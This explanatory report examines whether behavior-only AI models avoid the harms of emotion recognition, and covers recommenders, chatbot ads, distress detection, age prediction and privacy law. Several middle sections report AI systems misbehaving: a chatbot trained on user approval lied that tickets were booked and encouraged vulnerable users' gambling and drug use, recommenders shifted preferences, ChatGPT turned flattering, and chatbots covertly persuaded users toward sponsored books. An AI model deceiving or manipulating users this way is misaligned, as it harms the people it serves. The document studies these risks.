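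A manager can test a label such as "disengaged" by replacing it with the records behind it. "Sent 40% fewer messages than last month" gives the analyst being described something specific to explain. If the manager still wants to write "disengaged", the word must mean something more than the records show, probably a claim about her attitude.

A model that predicts only behavior makes no claim about a person's mind, but even a precise forecast can be harder for her to dispute than a label for her emotions. If software labels a worker unhappy, she can say that she is happy, and she is better placed than anyone else to know. If it gives her a 70% chance of quitting, her statement that she plans to stay does not contradict the forecast, because 30% of such workers do stay. The model may also have no way to take her statement into account.

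Employers who lose one method of probing workers can keep using others. Roemmich and colleagues recount that lie detectors were common in American workplaces by the late 1970s, and that a 1988 law banned most private employers from using them. Keystroke logging and screen capture, which had emerged in the same decade, continued to spread. The EU's AI Act generally bans emotion recognition at work, which may now give employers there a similar incentive to prefer behavioral labels.

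### Protecting the data but not the conclusion

Engineers have developed many ways to make emotion recognition more private, but most protect the input data. Chowdhary and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2019 to 2024 that proposed technical solutions. Of these, 39 described the input data, such as faces, voices or brain signals, as sensitive. Only six considered the sensitivity of the output, the inferred emotion.

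The most common way to prevent leaks of input data was federated learning, in which a model trains on each person's device so that the raw data can stay there. Other methods altered the data to hide a person's identity, age or sex while keeping the emotion detectable. *Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction* (2025) describes adding noise to recordings for this purpose. These methods can protect a worker's voice recordings from theft, but her manager still receives the model's conclusion that she is angry.

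Only two of the 62 papers presented methods meant to prevent emotion recognition itself. One method altered facial images so that software could not detect brief expressions that people try to suppress. The other added noise to speech so that companies could not infer emotions from smart-speaker recordings.

Some developers switched to data they considered less sensitive, and the reasoning behind behavior-only inputs is similar. One team used information such as traffic, weather and the temperature in the car instead of drivers' faces and voices, but its system still inferred how the driver felt. This team was also the only one in the review to include a user study, which asked people what data they were willing to share.

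The review covered only emotion recognition and searched mainly two engineering databases, so it does not show how often developers of behavioral models make the same choice. But behavioral models could easily have the same gap. A store could keep the record of a shopper's clicks on her own phone and still tell a lender that she is likely to miss a payment, and the lender could then refuse her a loan.

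### Which objections carry over

The table covers a model that predicts only events that someone can later observe, such as a canceled subscription. The objection in the first row would apply in full to a model that produces a "disengagement score" instead.

| Objection to emotion recognition | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can independently confirm the feeling | Not at all | The model predicts an event, and records can show whether it happened |
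| Patterns may fail for other people or situations | Fully | Behavior also varies with culture, circumstances and the individual |
| Software intrudes by inferring what people feel | Partly | The model names no feeling, but a manager may infer one from its output |
| Constant monitoring is stressful | Fully | Behavioral models can require just as much monitoring |
| Employers make serious decisions on thin evidence | Fully | A forecast can cost someone a job or a promotion |
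| People change how they act to suit the software | Fully | They can adapt to any measurement that affects them |
| The institution overrules a person's account of her feelings | Partly | The model does not contradict her account, but may leave no way to consider it |
| Technical fixes protect the data but not the conclusion | Fully | A forecast can do harm even if the records behind it stay private |

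## Can a system exploit people without representing what they feel?

A system can exploit people without a variable for loneliness or fatigue, by learning which treatment gets the response it is rewarded for. It needs behavior that reveals a weakness and some way to act on that weakness, such as a choice of offers, advertisements or replies.

### A store with two offers

Suppose an online store can show each visitor either a $20 skin cream or a $60 set that includes it. The program that chooses between them receives only the hour, the number of pauses during the visit and the customer's past purchases. Its reward is the money from each sale.

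The program first shows the offers at random. In 500 late-night visits with many pauses, the cream sells 80 times and brings in $1,600. In another 500 such visits, the set sells 60 times and brings in $3,600. From then on, the program mostly shows these visitors the set. Computer scientists call this kind of program a contextual bandit. It tries several actions, records the average reward of each in each situation, and increasingly picks the best.

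The table gives invented purchase rates for four kinds of visit. Average revenue is the price multiplied by the purchase rate.

| Visit | Buy the cream | Buy the set | Revenue from showing the cream | Revenue from showing the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime, few pauses | 20% | 4% | $4.00 | $2.40 |
| Daytime, many pauses | 15% | 4% | $3.00 | $2.40 |
| Late night, few pauses | 18% | 5% | $3.60 | $3.00 |
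| Late night, many pauses | 16% | 12% | $3.20 | $7.20 |

Data on past purchases makes the targeting more precise. If a quarter of the late-night pausers have bought the set before, and 24% of these previous buyers buy it again compared with 8% of the other pausers, showing it to a previous buyer earns $14.40 per visit, compared with $4.80 for the others. A program that could also send reminders would probably earn more by sending them to these previous buyers at midnight.

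Some people who pause late at night may buy the set because they are tired or lonely and resist less. Others may be nurses coming off a shift who compare products carefully and want it. The program would treat both groups the same way but exploit only the first.

Counting refunds would not necessarily change the program's choice. Even if half of the late-night buyers returned the set for a full refund, showing it would still earn $3.60 per visit, compared with $3.20 for the cream. Banning emotion variables would have no effect, because the program has none. Removing the hour and the pauses from its inputs could change the choice. If late-night visits with many pauses are 10% of the total and the other three kinds are 30% each, the cream earns an average of $3.50 per visit and the set $3.06, so without those inputs the program would show everyone the cream.

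### When choices don't reveal what people want

The store's program treats a purchase as a success. Many systems go further and treat people's choices as evidence of what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that this assumption can harm users even when a platform wants to make them happy.

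Their example is a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed the refill.

In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self, and the thoughtful self's preferences count as what the user really wants. The user views a stream of posts or videos one at a time. After each item, there is a probability q that the thoughtful self is still interested in more. There is also a probability p that the item hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Each item is worth v on average while the thoughtful self is interested and nothing afterward, and viewing it always costs W, the value of doing something else. This gives two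 averages for a session:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the time when the thoughtful self is interested, and the second covers the time when only impulse keeps the user there. If the net benefit would be negative, the thoughtful self doesn't open the app.

Take v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9. The table shows what happens as the content becomes harder to put down.

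| p | Items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quit. It could also have reached 14 items with p at zero, by offering content that held the thoughtful self's interest for longer. The net benefit would be 7 instead of 1, but the average session would be the same length. A charity's browser plug-in that reordered the feed would have the same problem if it relied on the same data.

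Tempting content can also be valuable, so Kleinberg and colleagues do not conclude that platforms should remove all of it. They suggest modeling the conflict between the two selves and supplementing engagement data with small amounts of other information. For example, a store could ask buyers a week later whether they were glad they bought the set, which would go beyond recording behavior to asking people what they think. The paper is theoretical and does not estimate how often engagement and benefit diverge on real platforms.

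### Recommenders that change what people want

The chip-eater's real preferences stay fixed in that model. A recommender system, which chooses the posts, videos or products a person sees, may also change that person's preferences. If some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, a system rewarded for long-term engagement has an incentive to move people toward those tastes.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to estimate such changes before a company deploys a new recommender. Their method has three steps:

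1. Train a network on records of what users were shown and what they chose. The network estimates each user's current preferences, and a fixed formula turns these into predicted choices. Training adjusts the estimates until the predictions fit the real choices.
2. Simulate the new recommender. The network predicts a choice, adds it to the user's history, updates the estimated preferences and repeats.
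3. Compare the resulting preferences with a baseline that the designers consider fairly safe.

One baseline is the user's initial preferences. Another is how those preferences would have developed if the user had seen random items, which Carroll and colleagues call natural preference shifts. They measure the distance from a baseline by asking how much the user would have valued the same items under the baseline preferences. If someone now enjoys items that their earlier self would have found worthless, the distance from their initial preferences is large.

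The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, which made them easier to satisfy. The table lists scores for the items that users chose under three recommenders. Higher scores mean greater value.

| Recommender | Value under current preferences | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
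| Rewarded for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Rewarded for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-term one, but its items had no value when judged by the users' initial preferences. The penalty prevented most of this loss of value but gave up some engagement. The penalty still worked when the researchers trained the recommender on choices simulated by the network, which had been trained only on behavior.

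The experiment shows that the incentive can produce manipulation, but not that it does so on real platforms, because the researchers built a setting to reward it. Their baselines are also debatable, because people can change for the better through what they read, and few would choose a random feed as the standard for their natural state.

The safeguard depends on estimating what people want, which is a mental state. Carroll and colleagues note that designers could define the measure on behavior alone, but would lose the separate account of preferences. A company that refused to model preferences could still build the recommender in the second row of the table, and the company would find it harder to notice the damage.

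### Language models trained to please users

A chatbot has more ways to influence someone than a feed does, because it writes its own replies. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when developers train a chatbot on users' approval. The researchers used Llama 3 8B, a small model by today's standards. A second language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the chatbot on them, and repeated the process.

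Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that their ticket was booked. In therapy-style chats, it learned to encourage gambling, drug use and violence in users who wanted permission. One simulated user, a pharmacist, was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for a lottery habit, and the trained model praised the plan as clever.

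At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies. The researchers then made most of the therapy users reward good advice instead. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving the rest appropriate advice.

In this version, the chatbot could read a note about each user's character, and the vulnerable users' notes implied that they were gullible or too dependent on it. Williams and colleagues then removed these psychological clues in follow-up tests, in which half of the users were vulnerable. In one test, the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, which was red for the vulnerable users and blue for the others. The chatbot still learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described them as gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more careful.

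In another test, vulnerable users and other users started with identical profiles and messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. This test is the closest match to a behavior-only system. It shows that a chatbot can target vulnerable users without a description of their character, but also that it can target many other people by mistake.

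The attempts to prevent this had mixed results:

- **Adding safety training:** even when standard safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, the harmful behavior in therapy chats fell only a little. The model's scores on safety tests improved, which could give developers false confidence.
- **Filtering the training data:** a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it judged harmful. This often helped, but in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about tickets and began talking users out of booking.
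- **Testing the finished model:** on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original.

The study's main weakness is that all the users were simulated and some of the situations were contrived (the booking tool always failed, for instance). The study shows that approval-based training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would do so.

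### Evidence from real users

A milder version of this problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI said the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update also included other changes, so the ratings may not be the only cause. The flattery was not known to single out vulnerable people.

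*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real user feedback on Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. It flagged a small share of conversations as having the potential to disempower users in ways they would regret. Those with moderate or severe potential received thumbs up more often than the average conversation. Real ratings can therefore reward the wrong behavior, as the simulated ones did. However, the ratings may also reflect users' considered wish to let someone else decide, and the result does not show that training on them made Claude worse.

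Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) directly tested influence on purchases in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book to receive, and randomly marked one in five books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked the sponsored books higher, and others talked to a chatbot based on one of five leading models.

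| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rank in search | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First place in the chatbot's list | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placing the sponsored books first made little difference, but the chatbot's persuasion nearly tripled their sales compared with search. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce this effect. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so the chatbot was not promoting them on their merits.

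It is less clear whether this was exploitation. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants $1 in place of their book, about a third kept the book, whether or not the chatbot had tried to persuade them. That share fell by about 5 percentage points after they learned which books were sponsored, so most of those who had kept their book still chose it over the money. A more expensive choice could do more harm. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when gently nudged by their instructions.

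### Facebook's document about teenagers

The best-known allegation of emotional targeting involves a company that did name users' feelings. In May 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked 23-page Facebook document. According to BuzzFeed News's *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*, the document described how Facebook could tell when users as young as 14 felt "worthless", "insecure" or "stressed". Facebook's algorithms analyzed what they posted and whom they interacted with. The document also explained how advertisers could reach these users when they "need a confidence boost".

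In its statement *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, Facebook called the premise of the article misleading and denied offering tools to target people by emotional state. It said an Australian researcher had done the analysis to show marketers how people express themselves, using anonymous and aggregated data that Facebook never used to target ads. It admitted that the research had bypassed its review process. In *I'm an ex-Facebook exec* (2017), an opinion piece in The Guardian, a former Facebook executive wrote that the company was lying if it meant to suggest that such targeting was impossible on its platform.

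The leaked document is evidence that someone at Facebook considered the idea worth describing to an advertiser, but not that any advertiser used it. Even if Facebook's denial is true, the kind of exploitation in the two-offer example could still happen. An ad system rewarded for clicks could learn to show beauty products to teenagers after certain patterns of posting, and the company could truthfully say that it had no tool for targeting insecurity.

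### Advertising in chatbots

Chatbot users often describe their worries in words, so an advertising system that reads their conversations has less to infer. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. By October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the ads were available in 89 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers.

OpenAI has loosened its ad rules since the launch. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, it promised not to show ads to users it believed to be under 18, or to place them near topics such as health, mental health or politics. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that by August OpenAI allowed some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March.

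According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system selects ads by "expected relevance and outcomes", using signals that include the context and intent of the conversation. If personalization is on, OpenAI may also use saved memories and recent chats. If it is off, the system uses the current topic and a few other signals, such as general location and device type, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. Advertisers see overall results but not the conversations.

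A system that interprets a user's intent attributes a mental state to them, even if it is only a wish for new running shoes, so this is not behavior-only modeling. The use of outcomes raises the same concern as the store's program. If sales are more likely after messages that sound desperate, a system rewarded for sales could learn this even if no one created a category for desperation. No public evidence shows that OpenAI's system has done so.

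Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an outside audit in which Emma Lurie and colleagues created 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and ethnic groups, and collected 3,602 ads. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% for each additional $1,000 of household income associated with an account. At that rate, a $20,000 difference would lower the odds by about a third. The cause could be OpenAI's system, the advertisers' choices or something else about the accounts, and seeing more ads is not in itself exploitation.

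OpenAI also says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a separate process in which a language model interprets the chat and nominates ads. The separation matters because, in the e-book experiment, persuasion by the chatbot had a much larger effect than placement alone, which had little. A newer format, Sponsored Agents, comes closer to persuasion. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of these business-sponsored chatbots, which users can talk to after clicking an ad. Users choose to start these conversations, but the experiment's results for labeled persuasion suggest that knowing about the sponsor may not protect them much.

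### What an explicit model of feelings would add

Systems that do represent feelings may be more dangerous, because they can apply what they learn to new situations. The store's program records only average revenues for two offers. To assess another product, it might need to show it 500 times in each of the four kinds of visit, or 2,000 visits in total. A system that had inferred "this customer is lonely at night" could offer her a dating subscription on her first visit to a different site, with a fitting message such as "You deserve some company tonight."

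The same simplification makes an intervening variable useful for prediction. The shopping simulator ShopMind showed that well-trained mental-state variables can improve forecasts of real clicks. A named feeling is also easier to sell or misuse than the records it was inferred from.

Naming the feeling at least lets auditors find it. A regulator who searches the first system for "lonely" will discover what it does. To detect the same harm in the store's program, the regulator would have to compare the offers different customers receive and find out whether the buyers regretted them. An explicit label can also be wrong. A system that mistook the nurse for a lonely person would make her a useless dating offer, while the store's program would go on selling her skin cream.

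It is uncertain how much precision psychological information adds in practice. The best-known test is a 2017 study by Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues, whose Facebook campaigns reached more than 3.5 million people. Ads matched to people's extraversion or openness got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalized ads. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook's software had chosen who saw each ad, partly by predicting who would respond, so the groups were not random and the matching may not have caused the whole difference.

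Even this psychological targeting relied on behavior. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers selected people who had liked pages associated with a trait. One campaign came fairly close to comparing psychological with behavioral targeting. It advertised a puzzle game to people already selected for their interest in similar games, a group the researchers judged to be introverted. An ad about winding down after a hard day did better than the company's usual ad about intense action. The new ad may have done better because it suited introverts, or it may have been a better ad regardless of personality.

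Larger experiments on political persuasion found little benefit from personalization. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts reported in 2024 that messages GPT-4 tailored to people's demographics and politics were persuasive, but not significantly more so than its untailored messages. In a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 British adults, Hackenburg and others found that a chatbot's training and instructions affected its persuasiveness much more than personalization did. These results may not apply to shopping, because people's tastes in products vary more than their reactions to a good argument. The experiments also used fairly stable facts about people, and none tested messages timed to a person's mood, the practice described in the leaked Facebook document.

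## What is lost if an assistant never considers a user's state of mind?

An assistant that never considers users' feelings can still exploit them, and it may also fail a user in danger. Suppose the shopper cancels an order and tells the store's chatbot that it doesn't matter, since she won't be around when the parcel comes. A behavior-only model might record a cancellation and predict that she won't reorder, but a person reading the message would want to know whether she is going on holiday or thinking of ending her life.

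Treating the shopper's message as a possible sign of suicidal intent attributes a mental state to her, even if only tentatively. A designer could avoid this with a program that shows a helpline number whenever certain words appear. But the program would miss her message, which contains none of the obvious words, and would show the number to a student who writes that an essay is killing him.

### How chatbots detect distress

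OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what percentage of users show possible signs of serious distress in a given week. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users. The last two columns give the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards in difficult test conversations, before and after an update to its GPT-5 model.

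| Possible sign | Users per week | Number of people | Before update | After update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI's own automated graders scored the replies. Clinicians who judged replies agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had guessed at random, so even experts often disagree about the right response to a distressed person.

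The prevalence estimates are sensitive to detection errors because the signs are so rare. If the detector flagged 0.15% of users, and wrongly flagged one user in every 1,000, two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases, but it does not publish its false-alarm rate or the share of real cases it catches.

Most flags could be wrong, as with screening for illness from typing. If 0.15% of users were at risk, and a detector found 90% of them but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, only 12% of the people it flagged would be at risk. That may be acceptable if flagged users are only shown a helpline number, but not if police are sent to them.

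Anthropic uses the milder response. Its *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a small model that scans conversations on Claude.ai for possible suicidal thoughts, including in fiction, and triggers a banner with helplines. Anthropic gives no error rates for this detector, but it does for Claude's replies. Claude Opus 4.5, a model it has since replaced, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk and refused almost no harmless requests. In longer conversations, it responded appropriately 86% of the time.

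Longer conversations seem harder, although the two tests differ in more than length. OpenAI also listed long conversations among the situations where its safeguards could fall short. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, found that Claude offered crisis resources to teenagers but could not reliably judge when to give information, listen or refer them to someone else.

### A failure alleged in court

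Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025 after discussing suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that its software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but did not end the conversations or alert anyone. His mother later said at a news conference that "this knew he was suicidal with a plan", as Wolffe reported in The Sacramento Bee. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

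If the family's account is correct, the software had inferred Adam's state of mind, but nobody acted on the inference. Detection protects a user only if it changes the chatbot's replies or brings in someone who can help. After the lawsuit, OpenAI planned alerts to parents but still did not report self-harm to the police because the chats were private, according to LAist.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) extends these alerts to adults who opt in. A user names a friend or relative, who must accept the role. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained staff then review the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour, and decide whether to send the contact a short notice without chat details.

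OpenAI concedes that a notice may not reflect exactly what the user is experiencing. A mistaken notice would give a friend a false idea of the user's state of mind. Even an accurate notice would expose something private, but to a contact the user chose in advance and can remove at any time.

### Guessing a user's age from behavior

Chatbot companies use age, which is not a state of mind, to decide how much protection a user needs. ChatGPT predicts whether an account belongs to someone under 18, even if the user has given a date of birth. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the signals it uses may include general topics of conversation, the times of day someone uses the service and how long the account has existed.

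ChatGPT limits content such as violent or romantic roleplay and advice on extreme dieting for users it predicts are under 18. OpenAI applies the same limits by default when it is unsure of a user's age. This default misses fewer teenagers but treats more adults as minors.

OpenAI admits that age prediction is "not perfect" but gives no error rate. In Zaman and Garimella's study of ChatGPT histories, a different model treated an interest in modern software as a sign of youth. Age prediction might likewise classify an adult who discusses video games after midnight as a teenager, or a 15-year-old who asks about bookkeeping for a family shop as an adult. The adult has a reason to appeal but the 15-year-old probably doesn't, so complaints would reveal little about the more dangerous error of treating a minor as an adult.

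An adult can correct a wrong guess about their age by sending a selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes the image within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age. Adults who refuse can keep using the teenage version.

The privacy objection is that people must show their face or identity documents to correct a guess based on ordinary behavior. Biometric Update, a trade publication, criticized OpenAI for calling the age check "identity-verification" without saying plainly that it uses biometrics. A mistake could have worse consequences for users of Anthropic, which requires them to be at least 18 and disables accounts confirmed to belong to minors. In late 2025, Anthropic was developing software to detect subtler signs of age in conversations.

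### Laws that require attention to a user's state

Some laws already make it illegal to offer a companion chatbot that ignores suicidal users. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (2025) requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer them to crisis services. The law took effect on November 5, 2025, according to the governor's announcement, carried by Flack Broadcasting.

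California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, bars companion chatbots from engaging with users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing suicide-related content. The protocol must include crisis referrals for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they made, without any personal information about users. They must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", so the law requires them to measure a mental state.

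A second California law, Senate Bill 1119, named after Adam Raine, requires a chatbot's operator to alert parents if the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm by their child. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that the governor signed it on September 10, 2026, and that OpenAI supported it. An alert could save a child whose parents don't know about the danger, but a teenager whose distress comes from violence at home may have good reason to fear it.

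In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI services that would require providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. This duty is broader than the one in the American laws, which mainly require a response to what users express.

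New York has since restricted how chatbots may discuss feelings with minors. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which the governor signed on October 28, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It bans a dozen features, including "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions", and sets penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The 2025 duty to detect suicidal expressions remains in place.

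The two New York laws could be hard to apply together. If a 15-year-old writes that she wants to die, her AI companion must refer her to help, but if she writes only that she has stopped eating lunch with her friends, asking whether she feels lonely might break the new law. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), the policy analyst Justine Gluck says it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

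The new law, which limits what chatbots do with feelings, also gives companies a reason to collect evidence of everyone's age. They may offer the banned features only to users they have determined to be adults, and they can't rely on a user's own claim. They must offer more than one way to check, including one that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must also delete the information immediately afterward, so Persona's seven-day retention period may be too long.

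### Can users correct a stated guess?

One argument for modeling mental states explicitly is that people can see and correct a stated guess. The store's chatbot might say, "You may be unsure about the delivery fee," and the shopper could reply that she understands the fee and is comparing prices. If the program instead only raised her score for "segment 14", she would never learn of the mistake. Gena makes a similar case for hypotheses that users can see and contest.

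An assistant's wording affects how easily a user can object to what it infers about their feelings. In a sample reply that OpenAI published, ChatGPT tells a user that they are "clearly scared and under a lot of stress". The user, who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, had mentioned stress but not fear. They could reject the word "scared" because they can see it, unlike a hidden score, but "clearly" makes it sound like a conclusion instead of a guess.

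Even a tentative guess can offend. An angry customer who reads "You may be feeling anxious" might conclude that the company is avoiding the complaint. A guess can also change how people see their own feelings. In a 2018 experiment by Victoria Hollis, Steve Whittaker and others, participants judged their own emotions differently depending on whether the skin-sensor readings they saw were described as stress or as something more positive. If a chatbot's guess has the same effect, a user's agreement is weak evidence that the guess was right.

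This concern is less serious for direct questions about suicide. A 2014 review by the psychiatrist Simon Wessely and others found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people whom researchers asked about them. The review covered questions from researchers, not chatbots, but it suggests that fear of planting the idea is a poor reason not to ask.

A stated guess also stays in the chat history. If the chatbot writes "You may be worried about money", the shopper's partner could later read both that sentence and her denial. Her correction also may not work, since the language models that Neplenbroek and colleagues tested sometimes kept a wrong inference about a user's identity after the user had contradicted it.

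ChatGPT's age category shows that people can contest an inference that has nothing to do with feelings. Users can see in their settings whether the system treats them as under 18, although not which signals led to that. They can contest the guess because OpenAI shows it to them and lets them appeal. A store could do the same for "segment 14" by explaining what the segment means and how it affects the offers a shopper sees.

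Age is easier to verify than a feeling, however, because a birth date can prove the system wrong, while no document can prove that someone is not suicidal. Users can easily dispute an explicit guess about their state of mind, but a cautious company may not believe them, because a suicidal person who fears intervention may also deny being suicidal.

For everyday tasks, an assistant can often avoid the problem by asking a factual question that helps the user without naming a feeling. Gena's robot asks whether the patient has taken the medicine, without calling them forgetful or evasive. The store's chatbot could ask whether the user wants to see the full price, including delivery.

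### Responding now or keeping a profile

A chatbot can use the current conversation alone to respond to someone who says they are desperate. A stored psychological profile outlasts that conversation and can affect unrelated tasks. If a chatbot records that a user is "emotionally unstable", it might later give them more timid advice about a job application, or a leak might reveal the label to an employer.

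Remembering some of what a user said in earlier chats can make an assistant's response to a crisis safer. A question that looks harmless on Tuesday may mean something different if the user described a suicide plan on Monday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry such information from one chat to another. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, not to personalize ChatGPT.

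In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the update improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. These figures are for GPT-5.5 Instant, which newer models have replaced. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so the remaining error rates are unknown.

The summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. That could mean that most had a small error or, if the lowest score was 1, that about one in six was badly wrong and the rest were perfect. The difference matters because a summary that falsely reports a suicide plan could make ChatGPT treat the user as dangerous or fragile in later chats. OpenAI's announcement does not say how long the summaries last or whether users can read or correct them.

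New York's new law would probably prevent ChatGPT from using such notes with minors. It bans the use of information about a minor's health or well-being that a chatbot acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session, with no exception for emergencies. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Governor Kathy Hochul said chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep" sensitive health information about minors. But this provision restricts only the use of the information. A company could still keep a record of what a 16-year-old said on Monday, but its chatbot would have to ignore it when she returned in crisis on Tuesday.

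A narrower rule could ban most uses of old information about a minor's feelings but allow a short-lived note after an explicit threat of suicide. The company would have to delete the note on a fixed date and could not use it for advertising or personalization. The teenager could also have the right to see the note and add a correction, even if the chatbot stayed cautious until the note was deleted.

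## How does privacy law treat what is inferred from behavior?

New York's new law limits what a chatbot may do with old information about a minor. General privacy law covers many more people and records. In Europe, it applies to the shopper's three abandoned baskets and to anything the store concludes from them. The strictest rules apply only if a record or conclusion reveals one of a short list of sensitive traits. The law usually treats conclusions about her behavior the same as conclusions about her mind.

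### Personal data and special category data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A log linked to the shopper's account qualifies. A log without her name can also qualify if someone could realistically trace it to her, for example through a cookie or a delivery address.

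Conclusions about a person can also be personal data. Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. In 2017, the EU Court of Justice held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. Information can relate to someone through its content, purpose or effect, and it can be an opinion. By this test, "leaves when fees appear", "worried about money" and "segment 14" are all personal data once the store attaches them to the shopper, even if they are false.

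A company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. One is the person's consent, and another is a "legitimate interest" of the company that the person's own interests do not override.

The rules are stricter for special category data, which include data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or union membership, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. A company may not use such data unless one of ten exceptions also applies. For an online store, explicit consent is usually the only realistic exception.

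The list includes some mental states, such as religious beliefs and political opinions, but leaves out feelings, intentions and money troubles. The label "worried about money" therefore gets the same basic protection as "leaves when fees appear". A record of someone's anxiety could be health data if it revealed something about their mental health, but a passing worry about a delivery fee would not.

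### Three rulings on indirect clues

The Court of Justice held in three rulings between 2022 and 2024 that special category data includes more than plain statements such as "I am Muslim".

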